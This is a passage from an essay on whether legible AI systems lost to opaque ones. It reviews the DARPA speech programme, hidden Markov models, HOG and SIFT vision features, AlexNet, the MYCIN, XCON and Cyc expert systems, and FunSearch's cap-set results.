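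But somebody has to write the specification. The 549-move mate is correct for chess without the fifty-move rule. Under tournament rules, either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Black could claim one during White's long middle phase. Checking the table more thoroughly would not reveal this mismatch, but a player who knows the rules would spot it immediately. De Man's tables take the fifty-move rule into account, which was possible because the rule is short and exact. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a fair loan decision or honest medical advice.

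People also use reasons to deal with cases nobody has checked. A player who knows why a surrounded ring of stones is in danger can defend a ring of a different shape, and a borrower who knows why a lender refused a loan can address the cause. A list of steps helps neither of them, even if every step has been verified.

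## Speech recognition and computer vision: how readable the losing systems were

In speech recognition and computer vision, some of the losing systems were hard to read and some of the winning ones were easy to read. Both fields look like better evidence than chess that opaque AI beats legible AI, because the usual story is that readable rules about language and readable descriptions of shapes lost to statistics, and then everything lost to neural networks. That story is roughly right about where the knowledge came from, though Sutton names the wrong winner of the speech competition.

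### The DARPA speech competition

In 1971 the American defence research agency now called DARPA began a five-year programme on speech understanding. A study group chaired by the AI pioneer Allen Newell had already set the target. By 1976 a program should accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It should handle a 1,000-word vocabulary with an artificial grammar and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. A program could therefore mishear a small word and still succeed if it carried out the right request.

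Carnegie Mellon University produced two of the final systems, Hearsay-II and Harpy. Both answered questions about a collection of computer-science abstracts.

Hearsay-II consisted of about a dozen separate programs called knowledge sources, each with its own expertise. One divided the sound into segments, another proposed words, and another checked the grammar. They communicated by posting guesses in a shared store, the blackboard, and a scheduler ran whichever program seemed most useful next. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, follow one spoken question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", through 39 steps. In outline:

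1. The system turned the sound into segments, then syllables, then 90 candidate words. Four of the six correct words were among them.
2. It joined neighbouring candidates into short sequences. The best were "are" at the start, rated 97 out of 100, and "and Feldman" at the end, rated 90.
3. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and the sound ruled out 277 of those. "Reddy" got 85, while the correct word, "any", got only 65.
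4. Working backwards from "and Feldman", the system found "Feigenbaum" (80, against 70 for "Weizenbaum") and then "by".
5. "Any" fitted both before "by" and after "are", so the system joined the two halves into a complete sentence. It tried rivals such as "are Reddy cited by", found nothing better and stopped.

Someone who knows no computer science can follow this trace and see why the misleading "Reddy" lost, which nobody could do with Deep Blue's logs. The ratings themselves are harder to interpret, because they used an arbitrary scale and were combined by rules that Erman and colleagues call ad hoc. A reader can see that "Feigenbaum" scored ten points higher than "Weizenbaum", but not what ten points mean. Hearsay-II was also only partly hand-coded, since its sound templates and the probabilities in its syllable rules came from labelled recordings.

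### Harpy's single network

Harpy used the same grammar as Hearsay-II, but its designers, Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy, dropped the cooperating programs. Before recognition began, a compiler combined the grammar, a pronunciation dictionary and rules for how sounds change between words into one network. Each route through the network was a pronunciation of a permitted sentence. A toy grammar in the paper allows six sentences, including "please help me" and "please show us everything". The network for the full task had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile.

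Harpy then looked for the route that best matched the recording, using a method called beam search. It took the sound segments from left to right, extended every surviving route by one node, and added a penalty for any mismatch between the node and the sound. After each segment, it dropped the routes that had fallen too far behind the best one. Suppose three routes have penalties of 12, 15 and 30, and the permitted gap is 10. The first two survive, and the third is dropped permanently, even if the rest of the recording would have matched it perfectly. When many routes are close together, the search keeps them all and slows down. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

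The final results, as Erman and colleagues report them, were:

| System | Sentences with the wrong meaning | Speakers tested | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 5 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 9%, or 26% with a harder grammar | 1 | 85 |
| HWIM | 56% | 3 | 500 |
| SDC | 76% | 1 | 92 |

Bolt Beranek and Newman's HWIM and the System Development Corporation's entry used less restrictive grammars than Harpy, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Harpy's. Hearsay-II's scores are comparable, although Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives it 16% on the easier grammar instead of 9%. Reddy reports that Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and got 3% of words wrong. Harpy was the only system that clearly met the target.

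Erman and colleagues suggest three reasons for Harpy's lead over Hearsay-II. Harpy's search took so little computation that it could keep considering doubtful paths for longer, its developers had tested and tuned it more, and it had better hand-written rules for how sounds change where words meet.

Sutton could fairly cite Harpy's search as support, because a simple procedure that explored more possibilities beat Hearsay-II's elaborate arrangement of experts. But Harpy used a third as much computation as Hearsay-II to recognise each second of speech, and part of its advantage came from better knowledge of phonetics. Reddy calls speech understanding one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

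Harpy's victory is also poor evidence that opaque systems do better. Its search can be explained in a paragraph, whereas Hearsay-II's behaviour depended on the order in which a scheduler ran a dozen programs. People could still read the grammar and dictionary that the compiler had built the network from. However, Harpy could report only that a sentence matched the sound best, much as the chess robot could report only that its move had the smallest loss. It could not give an account like the one about "Reddy".

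### What Sutton's history gets wrong

Sutton writes that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models (HMMs) beat methods based on human knowledge in the 1970s DARPA competition. An HMM describes speech as a chain of unseen states, with probabilities for moving between states and for the sounds each state produces. Harpy did not use an HMM. Its network left out the transition probabilities, according to the abstract of Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*.

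In 1974, James Baker demonstrated Dragon, an HMM system at Carnegie Mellon. It searched every route through its network, so it was guaranteed to find the best one. Reddy reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, compared with 69% for the original Hearsay, but ran five to ten times slower than Hearsay. Harpy's designers kept Dragon's idea of a single network but dropped the probabilities and the exhaustive search.

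Frederick Jelinek's recollection does agree with Sutton's version. Jelinek ran IBM's speech group, which attended the programme's meetings but didn't compete. In a lecture published as *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), he called Dragon "clearly the best" of the recognisers and Harpy the best of the others. But he gave no scores and had spent his career promoting HMMs, and the published results from the end of the programme favour Harpy.

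The speech scientist Dennis Klatt, who reviewed the programme in 1977, drew a more mixed lesson from Dragon and Harpy, crediting both simple search and expert knowledge. *Dynamic Programming Search for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Ney and Ortmanns, 1999) quotes his view that searching a graph of expected sounds may seem foolish to an expert in phonetics but can work very well "if the proper acoustic-phonetic details are embodied in the structure".

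HMMs did eventually win. The survey *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* dates their success to shortly after 1984, when the agency began a new speech programme. Sutton is therefore right about which method prevailed, but his date is about a decade too early. The longer record also contains some good evidence for him. Ney and Ortmanns recall that, twenty years before they wrote, some experts had expected progress to come from abandoning "primitive techniques" such as statistics and beam search. By 1999 those techniques were being used with vocabularies of 20,000 words or more.

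### A hidden Markov model with two states

The statistical winner was easier to read than its reputation suggests. Suppose a recogniser reduces each hundredth of a second of sound to one of two symbols, a hiss or a hum. A model of the word "see" could have one state for *s* and one for *ee*:

| State | Chance of a hiss | Chance of a hum | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.9 | 0.1 | Stay with probability 0.6, or move to *ee* with probability 0.4 |
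| *ee* | 0.2 | 0.8 | Stay until the recording ends |

The recording is hiss, hiss, hum. If the word has to begin in *s* and end in *ee*, the model could have produced it in two ways:

- *s*, *s*, *ee* has probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.156.
- *s*, *ee*, *ee* has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.058.

The states are "hidden" because the recording fits both sequences, although the first is 2.7 times as likely. The total, about 0.21, is the probability that the word "see" would produce these sounds. The recogniser makes the same calculation for other words and chooses the sequence of words *W* that gives the highest value of

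P(sounds | *W*) × P(*W*)

where P(*W*) is how likely people are to say those words at all. Jelinek's group estimated P(*W*) by counting groups of three words. If "in the" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "morning" comes next in 10 of those cases, the chance of "morning" after "in the" is 1 in 20. They blended these figures with counts of pairs and single words, because a speaker will often use a group of three that the text doesn't contain.

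A training program adjusts the numbers in the table to make a collection of real recordings more probable. The 0.9 is learned, but it still means that *s* is usually a hiss. In the recognisers that the survey describes, each phoneme typically had three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. These recognisers used 256 sound templates in place of the hiss and the hum, which made 768 sound probabilities for one phoneme. To build a model of the word "table", Jelinek's group looked up its pronunciation in a dictionary and chained together models for *t*, *ei*, *b* and *l*.

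These models soon have too many numbers for a person to read. A phoneme sounds different depending on its neighbours, and about 50 phonemes give about 125,000 combinations of a phoneme with the one before and the one after. Giving each combination its own 768 probabilities would take 96 million numbers. Jelinek calls 125,000 models intolerable, and his group used an automatic procedure to merge similar contexts. A phonetician could still name what each number belonged to, so in Lipton's terms such a model is decomposable, but it is far too large to be simulatable.

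The most likely sequence of states also shows where the recogniser placed the boundary between one phoneme and the next. An engineer investigating an error can check whether the dictionary lacked a pronunciation, the sound model gave the wrong phoneme a higher probability, or the word counts outweighed the evidence from the sound. Unlike Hearsay-II's ratings, the probabilities have a definite meaning.

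KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, reports accuracy figures from one of Jelinek's later slides. Word models based on phonetic pronunciations were 35% accurate when experts estimated the statistics and 75% accurate when the statistics were estimated automatically. Models based on spelling, also with automatically estimated statistics, were 43% accurate.

The history doesn't describe the test, so the exact percentages deserve caution, but the rise from 35% to 75% comes close to the comparison that Sutton's claim requires. The units kept their names, so legibility hardly changed, and the improvement came from learning the numbers. Human knowledge still helped, as the spelling result shows, because discarding the phonetic pronunciations lowered the score by 32 points.

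### When networks replaced the named parts

*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* predicted that future progress would depend on finding better ways to build knowledge of speech into mathematical models. Over the following decades, as Sutton says, the field instead moved away from building in such knowledge, in two stages.

Around 2010, researchers began using deep neural networks to score how well each slice of sound fitted each HMM state, and errors fell sharply. The recogniser kept its states, pronunciation dictionary and separate model of word order, so an engineer could still see which phoneme it had chosen and when. But the networks replaced a fairly simple statistical description of each state's sounds with millions of weights, so nobody could easily say why a slice had scored higher as *b* than as *p*.

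Later systems, such as OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, went further and used one network trained to turn sound directly into text. Whisper has no pronunciation dictionary and no states labelled by phoneme. If it writes the wrong word, an engineer can't check a dictionary for a missing entry, and can't cleanly separate the effect of the sound from the effect of the network's learned predictions about which words are likely.

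This is a real loss of legibility, and it affected the trace as well as the reason. It is the best example in Sutton's speech history for the opaque reading. However, the first stage produced a large gain while keeping most of the named parts, so that gain didn't require abandoning them. The change to a single network is harder to judge because training data and computation grew enormously at the same time. The single network also saved developers from writing a dictionary for each language. That advantage depends on where the knowledge comes from, and it would remain if somebody found a way to read the network.

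### Hand-designed features in computer vision

Sutton's vision history begins with programs that searched for edges or "generalized cylinders", the tube-like parts that an old scheme used to describe objects. A program that reported a curved handle attached to a cup-shaped body would have given a readable reason for calling something a mug. These early losing programs fit fairly well with the view that opaque AI beats legible AI. But by the time deep networks arrived, their leading rivals were of a different kind.

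The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which David Lowe introduced in 1999, finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each one. It divides the area into a 4 × 4 grid of cells. Within each cell, it measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8, or 128, numbers for each point.

HOG, short for "histograms of oriented gradients", applies a similar idea to a whole window instead of selected points. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed it in 2005 to find pedestrians. Their window of 64 × 128 pixels contains 105 overlapping blocks of four cells, with nine edge directions per cell, so HOG describes the window with 105 × 4 × 9 = 3,780 numbers. Anyone can look up what each number measures, such as the strength of near-vertical edges in a small square by the left knee.

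Engineers added another layer to recognise whole images. A photograph can yield thousands of SIFT descriptions, but a classifier needs a list of fixed length. One of the best methods, the Fisher vector, first sorts descriptions from many photographs into overlapping clusters, for example 256 of them. For a new image, it records how the descriptions differ from each cluster's average and typical spread. If the engineers compressed each description to 64 numbers, the result has 2 × 256 × 64, or 32,768, entries. A learning algorithm then gives each entry a separate weight for each category, such as "dog" or "bus".

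Every step has a short formula, so the procedure is legible. But a typical entry records something like the average offset from cluster 137 along the 22nd compressed direction, and thousands of such entries contribute to labeling a picture as a dog. Even though people designed the features, they already couldn't tell why the system produced a given label.

### Turning features back into pictures

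Researchers who worked with these features every day had trouble understanding what their programs did. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2012) begins with a detector that confidently found a car in a patch of lake. According to the paper, vision researchers often couldn't explain such failures. Some blamed the features, some the training data and others the learning algorithm. The features had too many dimensions to inspect directly.

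The team therefore built a program to turn HOG features back into images (the project's website calls it HOGgles, for "HOG goggles"). Many different images produce the same HOG numbers, so the program could only produce a plausible one. It learned around 1,000 pairs from about a million training examples, each pair an image fragment and its matching HOG pattern. To invert a new set of features, it found a weighted combination of HOG patterns that reproduced them, then added up the corresponding image fragments with the same weights.

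In the reconstructed picture, the patch of lake looked like a car. Other false alarms that had seemed inexplicable, such as chairs found in buses and people found in cherries, also looked like the objects the detector had reported. The detector's mistakes looked reasonable once someone could see what information the features had kept.

Vondrick and colleagues also tested how well people could read HOG features. They took 2,000 image windows that contained objects from 20 categories and asked online workers to name the objects, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. Workers were right 19% of the time when they saw the standard HOG diagram, a grid of small strokes showing edge directions, and 38% of the time when they saw the reconstructed images. Doctoral students in computer vision were right 23% of the time with the standard diagram and recognised none of the sheep or sofas.

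In another experiment, groups of 25 workers did the detector's job, looking at reconstructed images and judging whether each contained, for instance, a chair. They did about as well as the machine on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. When workers saw the original chair photographs instead, they were almost perfect. The team concluded that HOG throws away too much of the image, and that better learning algorithms or more data would probably not correct many of the false alarms.

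That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment, because a reconstruction can lose information contained in the original numbers, which the learning algorithm uses directly. The reconstructions also depend on what the program learned from ordinary photographs, so it may add plausible detail. But the study shows clearly that people can write a feature's entire definition and still need a learned tool to understand its effects. A later version, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), uses the same algorithm to invert HOG features and the internal features of neural networks.

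### AlexNet and the 2012 ImageNet contest

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples, with five guesses per photograph. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the convolutional network now called AlexNet, whose guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3% of the test images. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on SIFT and other hand-designed features encoded as Fisher vectors, missed 26.2%. AlexNet's winning entry used some extra training images, but a version without them missed only 16.4%.

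AlexNet had about 60 million learned weights, and nobody could tell from them why it labeled a picture a leopard. But its designers gave up less legibility than the slogan "opaque AI beats legible AI" implies. They replaced hand-defined features with learned ones that somebody would have to investigate afterwards. Many of the filters in the first layer turned out to respond to edges at particular angles, much as SIFT and HOG do. Features in later layers were much harder to interpret.

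Nobody could briefly explain why the runner-up labeled a picture a leopard either, so legibility at that level can't explain why it lost by nearly 11 points. A much better explanation is that AlexNet learned its features from the images and used graphics processors to do so on a large scale, which is what Sutton's claim would predict.

The changes in speech and vision affected legibility in quite different ways:

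| Change | Procedure | Trace | Reason for an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II to Harpy | Became simpler | Stayed readable, but with less of a story | Became thinner |
| Hand-set statistics to learned HMMs | Stayed readable | Kept its named phonemes and words | Changed little |
| HMMs to a single speech network | Stayed readable as a general recipe | Lost its named phonemes | Mostly disappeared |
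| SIFT and HOG pipelines to AlexNet | Stayed readable as a general recipe | Lost the known definition of each feature | Was already mostly missing |

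## MYCIN, XCON and Cyc: hand-written knowledge that became hard to follow

The speech and vision systems that lost to neural networks mostly combined hand-written knowledge with statistics learned from data. Expert systems are a purer test of the premise that hand-coded systems are legible, because their builders questioned specialists and wrote their answers as rules. The builders of MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, also wanted doctors to be able to read those rules, so MYCIN should have been legible if any hand-coded system was.

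### MYCIN's rules and the commands WHY and HOW

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give several of MYCIN's rules in English. Rule 037 has four conditions:

- the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain);
- it is rod-shaped;
- it can grow with or without oxygen;
- the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

If all four conditions hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which rates how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, with 1 meaning certainty.

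MYCIN used such rules by backward chaining. It started from a question, looked for rules whose conclusions would answer it, and treated the conditions of those rules as new questions. In one consultation, the steps were:

1. The program wanted to identify an organism from a blood culture.
2. Rule 003 could help, but it needed to know the organism's family.
3. Rule 037 could supply the family, and the program had already established the first three conditions.
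4. No rule could settle the fourth condition, so the program asked the doctor whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital.

The doctor could type WHY instead of answering. The program then printed rule 037, listing the conditions it had established separately from the one it was asking about. Typing WHY again brought up rule 003, which depended on the result of rule 037. The doctor could also type HOW and a condition's number to find out where it came from. The finding about oxygen came from rule 027, and the Gram stain came from the doctor's answer to question 11.

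MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, including which rules had failed and why. People had written the rules using about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English or find all the rules that pointed to a given organism. MYCIN's explanations came directly from the record of what it had done, unlike the human chess player's stated reason for the queen move.

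### What the rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained none of this explanation. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for example when the infection might kill the child.

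Clancey met the same problem on a larger scale when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules came from experts, and MYCIN could already display its reasoning, but Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could do for a student. The rules lacked the medical justification for each conclusion and the strategy behind the order of the questions.

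If a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids, and there is only circumstantial evidence about the cause, MYCIN's rule 543 suggests *E. coli* (0.4) and two other bacteria. Doctors accept this because steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Asking WHY repeatedly would not bring up that explanation, since each WHY only led to the next goal. Clancey adds in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 journal article, that the rules never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example from treatment. One rule prescribed two drugs together for serious *Pseudomonas* infections but did not state that each makes the other more effective.

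MYCIN's strategy was just as hard to see. It tried competing rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation, this led it to ask in turn about neurosurgery, crowded housing and alcoholism, a sequence with no plan behind it, though a student would naturally look for one. Elsewhere, rule writers deliberately listed "the infection is meningitis" before "the meningitis is bacterial" so that the program would settle the broader question first. Someone reading the printed rules couldn't tell which orderings were deliberate.

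The builders could not always have supplied the missing reasons. When Clancey asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. He concluded that many of the rules were shortcuts that had evolved through practice. Some reasons doctors gave were wrong. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited the explanation, but the sign was still useful.

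So MYCIN's procedure and trace were legible, but they often left out the reason for a conclusion. Endgame tables are similar, although MYCIN's trace was short enough for a doctor to read during a consultation.

### How XCON grew

XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computers, had far more rules than MYCIN, a research program with a few hundred. DEC's customers could order almost any combination of components, and some orders left out essential parts or included parts that wouldn't work together. XCON corrected such orders and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets.

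John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version of XCON. It had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*. It had grown to about 1,000 roughly a year later, by the time DEC's own staff could maintain it, and then grew to 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is around 60 changed rules a week. At one minute per rule, a person could read all 6,200 in about 103 hours, but would have to keep rereading to stay up to date.

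XCON did its job well. According to Middlesex University's course notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Soloway and colleagues also call its performance satisfactory, but they worried that the program was becoming harder and harder to change. One of them, Bachant, knew the program from years of working on it.

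DEC kept bringing out new products, and any configuration program would have had to keep up with them, so the high rate of change is not itself a sign of illegibility. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year, and calls the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid the most serious drawback of the approach. Most of the first maintainers were also engineers without expertise in AI, and none knew the programming language. DEC later trained people to support such systems through a fourteen-week course and then a nine-month apprenticeship. Even so, a system that takes about a year of training to maintain is not legible to everyone who can read an if-then sentence.

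### Rules that interfere with one another

XCON worked in the opposite direction from MYCIN, starting from the order and applying rules to the facts in its memory. Each rule could add or change facts that other rules depended on. Several rules often matched at once, so the language needed a way to choose between them, which programmers call conflict resolution. The University of Hamburg's lecture slides *Pattern-directed Inference Systems* list several policies for this, such as preferring the rule that matches the most recent facts.

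An invented example shows how a sensible new rule can then spoil the work of an old one. Suppose a disk controller fits only in slot 3, slots 3 and 4 are free, and the order lists a controller followed by a disk drive. The program has two rules:

- **A:** If a disk controller has no slot and slot 3 is free, put the controller in slot 3.
- **B:** If any other board has no slot, put it in the lowest-numbered free slot.

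Only rule A applies, and the controller goes where it should. Then a maintainer adds another rule:

- **C:** If the order contains a disk drive but no adapter board, add an adapter board.

Now A and C both apply. The drive entered the memory after the controller, so the program runs C first. C adds an adapter board, which is newer still, so the program runs B next and puts the adapter in slot 3, leaving no slot for the controller.

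All three rules look correct, and the new one has nothing to do with controllers or slots. A maintainer could find the cause from a trace after the failure. To predict it, the maintainer would have had to consider this combination of rules, the order in which the facts arrived and the policy for choosing between matches. A system with 6,200 rules has about 19 million pairs of rules. Most never interact, but the maintainer has to know which ones do.

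Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". They trace much of the difficulty in large rule-based systems to rules whose function nobody has clearly specified. Some rules express domain knowledge, for example, while others mainly control the order in which the program does things. MYCIN had the same defect on a smaller scale. Clancey reports that people who had not written its rules found them difficult to modify.

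### Rewriting the rules to make them easier to follow

DEC responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it to make the program easier to maintain. Soloway and colleagues predicted that the new version would be easier to maintain, but they assessed it while DEC was still writing it, so their study can't show how much the rewrite helped in practice.

Yen and colleagues' own system, CLASP, illustrates the general remedy. In CLASP, a rule's action names the task to perform. One rule might make the program display a car's status when the driver opens the door. Separate pieces of code handle low tyre pressure, low brake fluid and so on. Each task has an explicit policy for choosing between these pieces, so a programmer can look up whether the program will run one or all of them. The paper supports the design with a simple example, but has no maintenance record from a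 large system.

Clancey's group did something similar with MYCIN. Their new program, NEOMYCIN, separated medical facts from general strategies such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". It stored explicit links between diseases, causes and symptoms, so the same strategy could apply to different illnesses. The group needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to work out what the rules were for. Clancey also describes a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that bacteria from the mouth and throat can get into an alcoholic patient's lungs, and that the patient is more susceptible to infection.

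People wrote the rules for both the old program and the new ones, but the new programs could provide reasons that the old one couldn't. Hand-coded systems could therefore vary widely in how legible they were.

Clancey later observed that spelling out when a rule should apply, which makes a program more legible, can also make it less robust. One of NEOMYCIN's strategies was to ask general questions before specific ones. A more explicit version would give the conditions for doing so, such as that the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need to know how rare every finding was and whether the doctor was in a hurry, and it might fail to use the strategy when it would have helped. Clancey gives no measurement of this loss. He also thought doctors used causal explanations mainly to check a conclusion or deal with an unusual case, and that a student who always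 reasoned from causes would be slow.

### Cyc and its thirty million assertions

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, was the most ambitious attempt to write knowledge by hand. He wanted to give a computer the common sense that people rarely bother to state, such as the fact that people stop buying things when they die. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. At ten seconds per assertion, a person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need about 42 years to read them all.

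People could still trace Cyc's individual conclusions. In one of Lenat's best-known examples, a user searches for a picture of someone smiling and Cyc finds one of a man helping his daughter take her first step. The match rests on a few ordinary beliefs: parents love their children, a first step is an achievement, people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and happy people smile. Anyone can follow this argument and object to a particular step. It also explains why the conclusion holds, which MYCIN's traces often did not.

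Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI describes Cyc processing an account of a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had an assertion that people don't have electrical parts, but it treated Fred and his razor as a single thing with electrical parts while he was shaving. So it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. The trace makes the mistake easy to understand. But someone could have read the assertions about people and razors beforehand, agreed with each one, and not expected the question.

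Cyc's defenders don't think its size makes it opaque. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that a trustworthy system should be able to give its reasoning and the sources behind it, and that Cyc could do this where language models couldn't. They suggested combining the two approaches. Cyc also divided its assertions into contexts, so that vampires could exist in a novel but not in the real world. To check an answer, a person therefore needed to look only at the assertions behind it, in the contexts where they held.

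This is a good defence of Cyc's legibility for the answers it gave. It is less helpful for predicting what Cyc will conclude, or for explaining why it failed to find an answer that follows from its assertions. Cyc relied on more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules to search so many assertions in a reasonable time, so what it found depended on the modules as well as the assertions. Liu regards the project as a failure, but that judgement is about what Cyc could do and doesn't show that readable assertions were the cause.

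### Readable parts and a comprehensible whole

All three systems were still much more legible than a neural network with as many weights as they had rules or assertions. An engineer could find every MYCIN rule about *Neisseria*, read one, decide it was wrong and change it, whereas a single weight in a network has no meaning that a doctor could dispute. Clancey himself says that writing medical knowledge out explicitly lets people examine and improve it, and his critique depended on being able to read the rules.

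But a rule can be misleading when read alone. One MYCIN rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. A reader might infer that alcoholism affects the risk of meningitis differently in younger patients, but MYCIN's developers had added the age condition only to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. The certainty factors were also ambiguous, because in rules about causes, a 0.4 combined the developers' view of how likely a diagnosis was with their view of how important it was to consider that diagnosis when choosing a treatment. The meanings of names also changed as the developers added rules. "Significance", for example, came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a sample.

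As the slot example shows, someone could understand every rule and still not understand the system. Writing knowledge by hand produces parts that people can read, at least roughly, but not a whole that they can comprehend, and a programmer who tried to hand-code a chatbot would presumably run into the same problem. XCON's maintainers had thousands of readable pieces but, unlike the laptop makers in Filan's example, no clear account of how they combined. RIME's designers were trying to provide that account.

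The premise that hand-coded systems are legible is therefore too strong. They are usually easier to read part by part than large neural networks, so someone could still argue that the more legible kind of system lost. But it is hard to argue from XCON that legibility was the handicap, because DEC's maintainers struggled when they couldn't follow the program well enough, and the company paid for a rewrite to make it easier to follow.

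## FunSearch and Lion: programs found by search that people can read

DEC's engineers struggled to follow XCON's rules even though they had written them. But a general search, run on a large scale, sometimes produces a few lines of source code that an expert can read, simplify and learn from.

### How FunSearch works

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, is meant for problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to score. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, explain that the user supplies a scoring function and the skeleton of a program with one crucial part to fill in. FunSearch then repeats a cycle:

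1. It picks two stored programs, favouring those with high scores and, among programs with the same scores, the shorter ones.
2. It puts both into a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the heading of a new version with no code under it.
3. A language model writes the new version.
4. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it, discarding it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
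5. FunSearch stores the survivors, which can then appear in later prompts.

FunSearch keeps its stored programs in separate groups called "islands". Every four hours it wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single idea. The language model was Codey, which Google had trained to write code, and the published results took about a million samples from it. The model's weights never changed, so whatever the system learned about a problem was in the stored programs.

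### A larger cap set and a symmetry in the code

The main test was the cap set problem, which concerns strings of *n* digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these strings in which no three add up to zero in every position, where multiples of 3 count as 0. With two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding any other string would spoil it. For example, 22 can't be added because 00 + 11 + 22 gives 33. Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only for up to six digits.

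The skeleton for this problem starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the highest-priority string that doesn't break the rule. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities. If every string has the same priority and the program takes them in numerical order, it ends up with all the strings that contain no 2. For eight digits, that is 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256 strings. FunSearch found a priority function that gives 512, though only 4 of its 140 runs reached that size. The previous record was 496, according to Duede and Davey.

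The researchers then read the winning function and noticed that a string's priority depended on whether the same digit appeared at matching distances from its two ends. They worked out an explicit description of the 512 strings by simplifying the code, and saw that it resembled a known cap set of six-digit strings.

Reading the code was even more useful on a related question, how fast cap sets grow as the strings get longer. If the largest cap set for *n* digits has *c<sub>n</sub>* members, the capacity is the value that *c<sub>n</sub>*<sup>1/*n*</sup> approaches as *n* grows. The new record set gives a lower bound of only 512<sup>1/8</sup>, or about 2.18, and mathematicians using SAT solvers had already shown that the capacity is at least 2.2180. So the team used FunSearch to look for "admissible sets", which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. The first one raised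 the bound to 2.2184.

The program behind it treated its twelve coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers found that rotating the coordinates within any group left the whole set unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller, and the bound rose to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement therefore came after people had read the code. In the FunSearch section of *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers also credit the symmetries with the largest improvement in the bound for 20 years.

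The largest admissible set FunSearch found contains 237,984 strings, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long. Someone could in principle have found a symmetry in the list of strings, but only if they had thought to look for it. In this respect FunSearch's programs are much more useful to a mathematician than the giant proof about Pythagorean triples, which people can check but not understand.

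The mathematical importance of the results is open to dispute. The best known upper bound on the capacity is 2.756, so the true value is still very uncertain. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) argued that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted and that its contribution to mathematics was not unusually great. Even if the results are modest, people still learned from the code.

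### Bin-packing code that experts struggled to explain

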